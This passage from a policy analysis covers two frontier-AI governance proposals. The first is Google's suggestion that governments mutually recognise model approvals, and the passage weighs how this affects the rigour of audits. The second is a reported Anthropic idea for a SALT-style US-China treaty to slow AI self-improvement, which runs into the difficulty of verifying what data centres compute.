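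Google suggests that governments agree to accept one another's approvals, so that a model verified by the FARO would automatically pass elsewhere. This would save developers the cost of repeated assessments. But if the EU accepted a confidential audit of whether a developer had followed its own framework, instead of requiring it to meet the duties in the EU's code of practice, part of the saving would come from a weaker check. Mutual recognition protects people best when the strictest participant can refuse an approval it doesn't trust.

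No current forum has persuaded the United States and China to accept the same limits on frontier AI. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the 1970s US-Soviet agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos. They can also find data centres, but they can't show whether the computers inside are improving the next model or answering customers' questions.
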